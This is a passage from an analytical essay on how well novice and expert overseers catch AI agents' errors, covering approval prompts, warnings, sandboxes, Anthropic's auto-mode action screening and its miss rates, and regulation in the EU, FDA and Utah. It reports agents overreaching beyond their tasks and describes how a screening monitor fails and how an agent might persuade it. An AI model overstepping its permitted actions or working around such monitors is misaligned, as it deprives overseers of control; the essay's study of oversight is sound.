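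People accepted correct advice more often with the richest display than with the plainest (77.4 versus 67.8 percent), but they rejected wrong advice less often (35.4 versus 43.8 percent). They had mainly become more willing to agree. In signal detection terms, their threshold for accepting advice (*c*) fell from −0.31 to −0.56, while their ability to tell correct advice from wrong (*d′*) barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.38. The drop in rejections could be due to chance when all four displays are compared, but nothing suggests that the richer displays helped people spot errors.

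Accuracy still rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent with the richest display, because the AI was usually right. Per 100 judgments, people using that display accepted about seven more correct verdicts and rejected two fewer wrong ones. If missing an error is more than about 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the display does more harm than good.

When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25 percent, although the AI was no more accurate on those cars than on cars where its verdicts conflicted. Showing conflicting verdicts could have warned participants, but it had no effect. Participants who scored higher on car expertise rejected wrong advice more often. The paper also cites clinical imaging research in which more detailed output helped less experienced people most, so the result may not hold for every display.

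Another approach is to withhold the recommendation and let people test their own ideas. *Can Less Be More?* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills) tried this with 11 doctors and 10 medical students assessing children's broken forearms. When the system was wrong, the students seemed to do worse with this design than with an ordinary recommendation, and the doctors slightly better. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21), and a note beside the results gives their signs the opposite meaning, which would reverse both results. Still, the design may suit students less, because a student who doesn't know which diagnoses to consider has few ideas to test.

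An action log, which lists everything the agent did, is even more demanding because the reader has to know which of perhaps hundreds of entries matter.

### Approval prompts

The knowledge a person needs to answer an approval prompt depends on the prompt's wording. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

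People who see too many approval requests stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

Plainer wording in prompts may help less expert overseers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, with prompts that described each action in everyday language. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

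People who had to approve every action allowed 94 percent of the necessary actions and 40 percent of the unnecessary ones. That gives a *d′* of about 1.8, the same as the hypothetical "knowledgeable" overseer's, and deciding whether to buy a lounge pass took no technical knowledge. Forty percent is still a lot, though some of those approvals may reflect a different view of what the agent should do. For example, almost nine in ten people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which Yan counted as overreach.

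For a second group, an AI model selected which actions people were asked to approve. It flagged all seven overreaching actions and cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10. But people still approved 46 percent of the overreaching actions, and having fewer prompts did not improve their decisions.

A third group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked 40 percent of the overreach, compared with 60 percent for people who were asked to approve each action. When an overreaching action needed their approval under these rules, they approved it two-thirds of the time. They felt as much in control as everyone else. Yan added some members of this group later without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

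Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone. A novice would then know which requests deserve a second look, but this is only a proposal.

### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an AI's output. In earlier work, Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, according to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. People often found the most effective versions frustrating.

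Ghosh and colleagues tested whether asking people to question an AI's plan helps them catch its errors, using a task closer to delegation. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another answered "what if" questions about how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The group that only identified assumptions accepted the fewest flawed results, but only its difference from the "what if" group was statistically significant. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful than the assumptions exercise.

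This result is uncertain because, in a second analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, those who looked for assumptions were less accurate than those who got no questions. But that analysis also reverses which tasks were hard, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backward. If so, the people who looked for assumptions were more accurate.

The study didn't compare people by how much they knew about the subject. A list of assumptions could show a novice one they had never considered, but not whether it is sound. The designer with the attrition model might have learned that the agent had made up its own definition of "left", but still not have seen why that made the accuracy figure meaningless.

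### Warnings

A warning takes almost no effort to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings. Participants sorted images of fictitious tissue samples by which of two cell colors was more common, a rule they had practiced beforehand. The AI gave wrong advice on ten of 60 samples, always of the same kind. The table shows how often participants misclassified those ten.

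| Experiment | Warning | With warning | Without warning | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 175 students | 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| 2: 198 adults | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | About 30% | Not tested |
| 3: 243 adults | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, some students learned instead that 80 percent of the advice was correct, which is the same information. They misclassified 20 percent, which was not clearly different from the rate in either of the other groups.

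In the third experiment, the same general warning that had worked before made almost no difference while the AI was on. Once the AI was off, people who had received the warning got 15 percent of such samples wrong, compared with 24 percent for people who had used the AI without the warning and 6 percent for people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute interpret this as partial protection, although the difference between the warned and unwarned groups wasn't statistically significant.

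People who worked alone made few mistakes, so participants had all the knowledge the task required, and the warning only had to get them to use it. A novice who can't check an agent's work would presumably benefit less. A hiring study by Kupfer and colleagues might help settle this, but two papers describe it differently. De Vries and colleagues cite it as showing that awareness of possible errors helps both experts and novices, with novices gaining most from detailed instructions. Vicente and Matute cite it among the evidence that warnings don't reliably work.

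People can also see an AI's errors for themselves. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on a task with a $0.50 reward. The average bid fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as failures increased. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no clear difference. Seeing more errors made people less willing to use the tool, but the experiment didn't test whether it helped them spot later errors.

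### An AI that declines to advise

When an AI withholds advice that is likely to be wrong, that advice can't mislead even a novice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tested how people react to such an AI over eight personal finance decisions. One group got no advice on two of the first six decisions, while the other group always got advice. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

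Among the 115 people who rated their financial skill highest, the acceptance rate was 53.3 percent with the AI that sometimes declined to advise and 38.2 percent with the one that always advised. Among the other 340, the rates were 68.1 and 73.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also found the selective AI less tiring. It seems mainly to have kept them from losing patience with constant advice.

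Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about errors. The advice was always right and the AI declined at random, so the experiment measured people's willingness to accept advice but couldn't measure their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The effect also depended on how expert people thought they were, while their actual accuracy before seeing advice made no clear difference.

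The larger potential benefit for novices, fewer wrong answers, therefore remains untested here. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10 of 100 tasks and a novice misses eight of them. If the agent declines ten tasks, five of which it would have got wrong, the novice would miss four errors at the same rate. But the novice would have to find another way to do the declined tasks, which may be hard for someone who delegated them because they didn't know how to do them.

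### Protections that need little knowledge

Writing an automated test takes expertise, but using it takes very little. A billing tool could include a test that checks whether a $50 payment and a $50 refund add up to zero, which would make the otherwise silent refund error in the programming experiment visible. A data-analysis tool could flag any model whose labels come from the same columns as its inputs. But tests catch only the errors their writers anticipated. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which developers who found an agent's code hard to review sometimes treated passing tests as evidence that the code was correct.

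A sandbox confines an agent to an isolated space, which limits the damage an error can do, whoever is supervising. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. A novice would therefore need a sandbox that someone else had set up. An agent can also do harm inside its limits. For example, an agent with access to a desktop folder can delete the photographs in it. Several of the people Salerno and colleagues studied described agents that stayed in the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to.

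Previews show an action's effects before it happens. Most people can't read a complicated deletion command, but they can understand "this will delete 48,218 files". A preview only helps if someone reads it, whereas an automatic backup works even if nobody was paying attention.

In the harm model, automatic backups that let both overseers undo 80 percent of the harm would cut the invented novice's expected loss from $64 to $16 per task and the expert's from $12 to $6. Without those backups, the novice could undo only 20 percent of the harm and the expert 60 percent, which partly explains the original gap between their losses. To bring the novice's loss down to $16 through better oversight alone, the miss rate would have to fall from 80 to 20 percent, lower than even the most advanced programmers managed with silent errors.

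Undo can't take back a sent email or a leaked password, and it helps only once someone has noticed the damage. A novice who doesn't notice the flaw in a notebook has no reason to restore a backup.

### Automatic screening of actions

Anthropic built auto mode because users were accepting 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and some had switched them off. In auto mode, a second AI model takes over most approvals. File reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review, and the user can inspect and reverse the edits later. For riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, the second model decides whether the user authorized them. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from this model so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

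The screening has two stages. A fast filter blocks anything suspicious, and a slower review then reconsiders what the filter blocked.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data leaks missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage removes most of the needless interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history.

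Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully, but few people seem to do that. Anthropic's paid testers missed the planted command 86 percent of the time, though the planted commands differed from the 52 actions. When the screening blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, it stops and asks the user.

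Screening suits novices because it doesn't depend on their understanding commands. But Anthropic measured false alarms on its own employees' work, and a novice's vaguer instructions might give the model less information. Screening also checks whether the agent is allowed to do something, not whether it does it well. It would have allowed the label leakage in the designer's notebook as an ordinary edit.

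### Adapting to the user

Since novices and experts need different help, an agent could estimate what its user knows and adjust its behavior. Claude can already rate a user's expertise from the transcript of a session. An agent might respond to a low rating by taking smaller steps, explaining consequences and checking in more often. Smaller steps could make errors easier to find, or they could produce more prompts that the user doesn't read.

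In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent that adjusts when it checks in with the user. It scores each proposed action on features such as the size of the change and how often the user has rejected similar ones, then either proceeds or asks. Users can also set firm limits, such as a folder the agent must never change. The design drew on a survey of 21 programmers, nearly all with at least eight years' experience. Eleven of them wanted check-ins at key milestones.

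Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks with simulated users. Given a cautious user's history, Hedwig asked about six of 11 operations, including all four that an AI judge rated as needing a check-in. Claude Code, which was given the same preferences in the form of written rules, asked about two of those four. Given a permissive user's history, Hedwig made four check-ins that the judge rated unnecessary. The test shows that the agent can adapt, but it didn't measure whether real people, let alone novices, would catch more errors.

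Hedwig also learns what users tolerate, which may have little to do with what they understand. In the test, it treated an approval rate of 90 percent or more as a sign that someone wanted fewer check-ins. The average Claude Code user's approval rate is 93 percent, which is above that threshold. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure. A novice who approves everything because they can't judge any of it could therefore look like a trusting expert and lose the protection of frequent check-ins. Asking users how expert they are is also a problem, because confidence and accuracy affected people's behavior differently in the abstention experiment.

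Misclassifying experts as novices also does harm, because the agent slows them down without benefit. Suppose an extra check-in is worth $9 per task to a novice, after subtracting the value of the time it takes, and costs an expert $3. With equal numbers of each, giving everyone the check-in gains an average of $3 per task. If the agent is equally accurate for both groups, giving the check-in only to people it classifies as novices gains more than $3 only when its accuracy is above 75 percent.

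This is a reason to adapt only the protections that take up people's attention. An expert loses almost nothing from an unnecessary backup, so there is little reason to guess who needs one. An agent could add check-ins when a user seems lost, but remove them only when the user explicitly chooses that.

### The designs compared

| Design | What it asks of the overseer | Evidence for novices | Evidence for experts |
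|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and detailed advice | Tell good reasons from bad ones | Nonprofessional car buyers accepted more advice, right and wrong | No professionals took part; buyers with more car expertise rejected more wrong advice |
| Action logs | Know which entries matter | People missed small errors in long logs; no separate figures | No separate figures |
| Approval prompts | Understand the action and keep paying attention | With plain wording, laypeople blocked 60% of overreach | Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts; expertise not reported |
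| Cognitive forcing | Make an effort and recognize a bad assumption | Mixed results; no comparison by domain expertise | Same |
| Warnings | Check the work | Fewer errors with the AI on in two of three experiments, on a task everyone could do | One hiring study, which other researchers describe differently |
| Declining to advise | Manage without advice | Slightly lower acceptance, possibly by chance | Self-rated experts accepted more advice, all of it right |
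| Automated tests | Notice a failed test | Little direct evidence | Developers sometimes trust passing tests too much |
| Sandboxes, previews, undo and backups | Set them up, read the preview or notice the damage | Individual accidents | Individual accidents |
| Automatic screening | Give clear instructions | No separate figures | Missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions from Anthropic employees' sessions |
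| Adaptive check-ins | Behave in a way that reveals what they know | Only proposed | Tested only on simulated users |

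## Should access depend on the overseer's expertise?

When an overseer lacks expertise, requiring a second opinion on the agent's work is probably better than refusing them the agent. Gating means making access to an agent, or to some of its actions, depend on a condition such as a professional license. Several laws and company policies already impose something like gating, but few require evidence that the overseer can find an error.

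### The EU's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must design the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since the students in Skitka's flight experiment underrated their automated aid but still followed most of its wrong recommendations.

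The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Neither article sets a test of competence or makes clear whether it means knowledge of the subject or of the tool. VDE, a German engineering association, points readers to the Act's article on AI literacy, which is closer to knowledge of the tool. On that reading, someone who had taken a course on AI could oversee a hiring system without knowing much about the jobs it fills. Companies often offer an organizational chart as proof of competent oversight, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, but a chart doesn't show whether the people with authority would notice a problem.

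The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless national or EU law considers this disproportionate for police or border authorities. If each person missed half of the false matches independently, both would miss a quarter. They will probably both miss more, because a false match that looks right to one person is likely to look right to the other.

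None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates for safety. It also weakened the duty on AI literacy, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's literacy but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

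Private users have no such duties, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes "personal non-professional activity". Someone who has an agent file a refund claim for their own television doesn't legally need to be competent to oversee the agent. The rules on overseers' competence therefore don't cover many of the novices who now use agents.

### Clinicians, patients and company terms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats some software differently depending on its intended users. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software that recommends diagnoses or treatments is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the intended user must be a licensed, registered or certified health professional who can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers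 is a device. A program that ranks treatments for an irregular heartbeat can therefore be exempt if it is meant for doctors, but not for patients.

Patients can still use such software, but the FDA may have to examine it when the user can't be expected to judge its advice. The FDA also supports wider access for nonprofessionals and doesn't enforce the requirements for some low-risk products. Its revised guidance set no new policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

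A license is a crude measure of expertise. The FDA's definition of a health professional includes dentists and clinical social workers, who may know little about irregular heartbeats. But the agency doesn't rely on the license where errors are hard to check. Software that analyzes medical images still counts as a medical device even if only radiologists use it. So does software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning.

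In August 2026, the FDA proposed grading the risk of medical products that use generative AI on two scales, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One scale runs from providing information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The user's expertise isn't a separate scale. The proposal is a discussion paper, so binding rules could be years away.

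AI companies' terms have also required professional involvement. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review advice in fields such as law, healthcare and finance before a business passed it on to consumers. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 barred tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and required human review of automated high-stakes decisions in areas including finance. An AI company can seldom tell whether a professional reviewed the advice, let alone how carefully. These terms do little to protect someone who asks a chatbot about their own contract and acts on the answer.

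Some AI companies limit access to vetted organizations, but they do so to prevent misuse rather than accidents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A skilled criminal might be excellent at catching an agent's errors but should still be refused access.

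### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is testing a system that limits access by task and by the AI's track record. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a service from Nolla Health whose AI began prescribing acne treatments in October. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. Patients don't need any medical knowledge to use the service.

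The state's licensing division is a party to the arrangement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for twelve months, only for the service Nolla proposed, and states that this is not an endorsement. The short list of drugs limits the harm an error can do. An unsuitable acne cream might irritate someone's skin, whereas a wrong dose of a blood thinner could kill them.

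The track record is weaker protection than it may seem. If the physicians found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). If they found none among 500, the rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. Both figures assume that the physicians catch every serious error, but people who review a long run of mostly correct output often miss some.

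An earlier pilot in Utah shows how hard such a record is to interpret. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and then a random sample of about 10 percent, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one physician had approved 97 percent of the recommendations.

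The physicians' agreement with the AI doesn't prove that it was right, though. Some physicians may have accepted a recommendation they would not have reached alone. They also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about.

On April 20, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended in a letter that the renewal pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The pilot continued despite the board's objection.

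### The case for gating by expertise

The main reason to restrict agents to qualified users is that novices let more errors through. Agents may also make more mistakes when they work from a novice's instructions, which would widen the gap in harm between novice and expert oversight.

Novices can't be relied on to ask for help, because they often don't know they need it. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who missed a silent error were confident in their solution. An optional review would therefore tend to attract people who already suspected a problem.

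The case for restricting access by expertise is stronger when someone else bears the loss. A person who risks their own money on an agent's advice can decide whether the risk is worth it. But people whose data leaked from applications built with Lovable had no say in who built those applications or how carefully. Governments require licenses to prescribe drugs or fly passengers partly for this reason, even though some unlicensed people could probably do these jobs well.

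### Would a credential pick the right people?

Restricting access works only if the entry requirement predicts who will catch errors, and common credentials predict this weakly. In the programming experiment, the correlation between self-rated skill and fixing silent errors was 0.34. If both measures follow a bell curve and a rule admitted only the half of programmers who rated themselves most skilled, about 61 percent of those admitted would be better than average at fixing these errors, compared with 50 percent under a lottery. About 39 percent of those turned away would also be better than average.

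A supporter of gating could reply that the real relationship is probably stronger than the measured one, because each participant faced only two silent errors and luck affected their results. A better entry test might also ask people to find mistakes in sample work instead of requiring a degree or job title. But someone would have to write such a test for every kind of task, and an agent's task can span several subjects. An accountant could pass a test on accounting and still overlook an exposed password.

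Even a perfect test would leave many errors uncaught, since experts miss many silent errors too. Cutting the miss rate from the beginners' 83 percent in the programming experiment to the advanced programmers' 43 percent would still be a large improvement. But an employer might treat a certified overseer as sufficient protection and give the agent wider permissions. If each missed error then did twice as much damage, the improvement would disappear.

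### People with no professional to turn to

The most serious objection is that restricting access by expertise would deny help to people who can't get it elsewhere. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer must either use an agent or write a defense alone. Suppose such tenants win 20 percent of their cases alone, 30 percent with an agent (including cases lost because of its errors) and 50 percent with a lawyer. The agent is much worse than a lawyer, but without it the tenants would lose 10 more cases in every 100.

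However, help from AI may not always be an improvement, since Cohen-Sasson found a higher dismissal rate for complaints that seemed to be AI-written. Researchers have to measure the benefit for each kind of task, and it may be larger for renewing a prescription than for suing someone. Utah justified its renewal pilot mainly as a way to improve access. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* argues that quick renewals will reduce missed doses and clinicians' administrative work.

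Governments could answer the objection by paying for professional help. Until they do, a ban on novices would mostly affect people who can't afford that help. Some of them would get around the ban by claiming false qualifications or using an unrestricted downloadable model, and they might lose any protections the original product had.

### Three policies on one population

An invented population shows how the alternatives compare. Novices and experts each delegate 500 tasks:

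| Task | Tasks per group | Value of the agent's help, per task | Harm from a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work, such as sorting files | 400 | $20 | $50 |
| Irreversible actions, such as payments | 80 | $50 | $1,000 |
| High-stakes documents, such as contracts | 20 | $700 | $10,000 |

The value is how much better off the person is than with their next best option, before subtracting any harm from errors. The harm is what remains after any repair. As in the earlier example of the harm model, the agent errs on 10 percent of novices' tasks, and novices miss 80 percent of those errors. It errs on 6 percent of experts' tasks, and experts miss 50 percent of those errors. Missed errors therefore affect 8 percent of novices' tasks and 3 percent of experts'. Without any new rule, these errors cost the novices $24,000 and the experts $9,000.

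The first policy bars novices from delegating at all. The second restricts irreversible actions by holding payments for a day so that people can cancel them. Suppose this prevents 75 percent of the harm from such actions and the delay costs $5 per action. The third requires an outside professional to review every high-stakes document for $150. Suppose the reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors that the overseer missed, slightly more than the share of silent errors that advanced programmers fixed.

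| Policy | Harm avoided | Cost, including lost help | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate by user | $24,000 | $26,000 | −$2,000 |
| Gate by irreversible action | $6,600 | $800 | $5,800 |
| Outside review of high-stakes documents | $13,200 | $6,000 | $7,200 |

Gating by user avoids the most harm but also gives up the most benefit. Barring novices only from payments and high-stakes documents would work better, with a net gain of $4,400, because they could still delegate routine work. Both of the other policies gain more.

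The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Gate by user | Gate by irreversible action | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$2,000 | $5,800 | $7,200 |
| The help is worth half as much to novices | $11,000 | $5,800 | $7,200 |
| Same, and the credential misclassifies 30% of each group | $2,600 | $5,800 | $7,200 |
| Delays prevent only 25% of the harm | −$2,000 | $1,400 | $7,200 |
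| Reviewers catch only 40% of the errors | −$2,000 | $5,800 | $2,800 |

The value of gating by user depends most on how much novices lose when they can't delegate. If they could hire an affordable professional instead, the agent's help might be worth half as much to them, and gating by user would become the best of the three policies. But a credential that wrongly admitted 30 percent of novices and turned away 30 percent of experts would eliminate most of that gain.

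The gap between novices and experts does not by itself justify excluding novices. The expected loss per task averages $48 for novices and $18 for experts, so admitting only experts makes sense when the agent's help is worth between $18 and $48 per task. If it is worth more, both groups should delegate, and if it is worth less, neither should. Here the help is worth $52 on average, slightly too much to justify excluding novices.

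Delaying payments works only if someone notices the mistake within the day. A novice who doesn't realize an invoice is fraudulent won't cancel the payment, so 75 percent may be too high for errors that take knowledge to spot. Outside review also depends on the reviewer spotting errors. If reviewers caught less than about 54 percent of the remaining errors, review would do worse than the delay.

Regulators could also combine the two policies, since they cover different tasks. Together, the policies would gain $13,000, which is more than gating by user would gain even when the help is worth half as much to novices. Excluding novices as well would then gain nothing.

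Expertise could still determine who needs a review. Of the $7,200 gained from outside review, $6,600 comes from novices' documents and only $600 from experts'. If reviewers caught 45 percent of the errors that experts had missed, instead of 60 percent, reviewing experts' work would cost more than it saved. So a rule could reasonably exempt people who had shown they could find errors in that kind of document. Exempting the wrong person would do some harm, but anyone wrongly refused an exemption could still use the agent and would only face an unnecessary $150 review.

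### Testing before release

Regulators can't choose well between these policies without knowing how many errors real users catch. In its August discussion paper, the FDA suggests evaluating medical AI somewhat as medical schools and hospitals evaluate physicians, first on benchmarks and then in clinical conditions. The test would cover the final product that people use, not just the underlying model, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Testing the final product matters because its interface affects what people notice. A benchmark mainly measures how often the AI is wrong (*p* in the harm model), so measuring the overseer's miss rate (*m*) requires a test with people.

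Developers could first record the mistakes an agent makes when novices delegate tasks in their own words, and when experts do. They could then plant the same kinds of mistakes in otherwise correct work and give that work to new participants. That way, the test includes the mistakes an agent tends to make when a novice's brief omits something.

Most of the work in the test should be correct. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did much better in later tasks, when they had reason to expect traps, so a test full of errors could make people look more vigilant than they would be in ordinary use. But a test with rare errors needs many tasks. If one task in 20 contained an error, developers would need 2,000 completed tasks to observe 100 chances to catch one.

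Test participants also have to resemble the product's customers. Suppose experts catch 60 percent of the errors and novices catch 20 percent. A test with 80 experts and 20 novices would give an average catch rate of 52 percent. If four-fifths of the customers were novices, the average among customers would be 28 percent. Developers should therefore report each group's catch rate separately, along with how they measured expertise and how much correct work each group rejected.

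These estimates need fairly large groups. With 100 novices who each face one planted error, a measured catch rate of 20 percent would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Developers would need about that many observations for each important kind of error, since a single average could hide a kind that almost nobody catches.

Covington notes that the FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for close monitoring afterward. Complaints and accident reports won't reveal most silent errors, so monitoring would have to include checks of work that seemed fine. Utah could also add a few prescriptions with known mistakes to the physicians' review queue and withdraw them before they reached a pharmacy. The state would learn how many mistakes its reviewers catch, which it can't learn from how often they agree with the AI.
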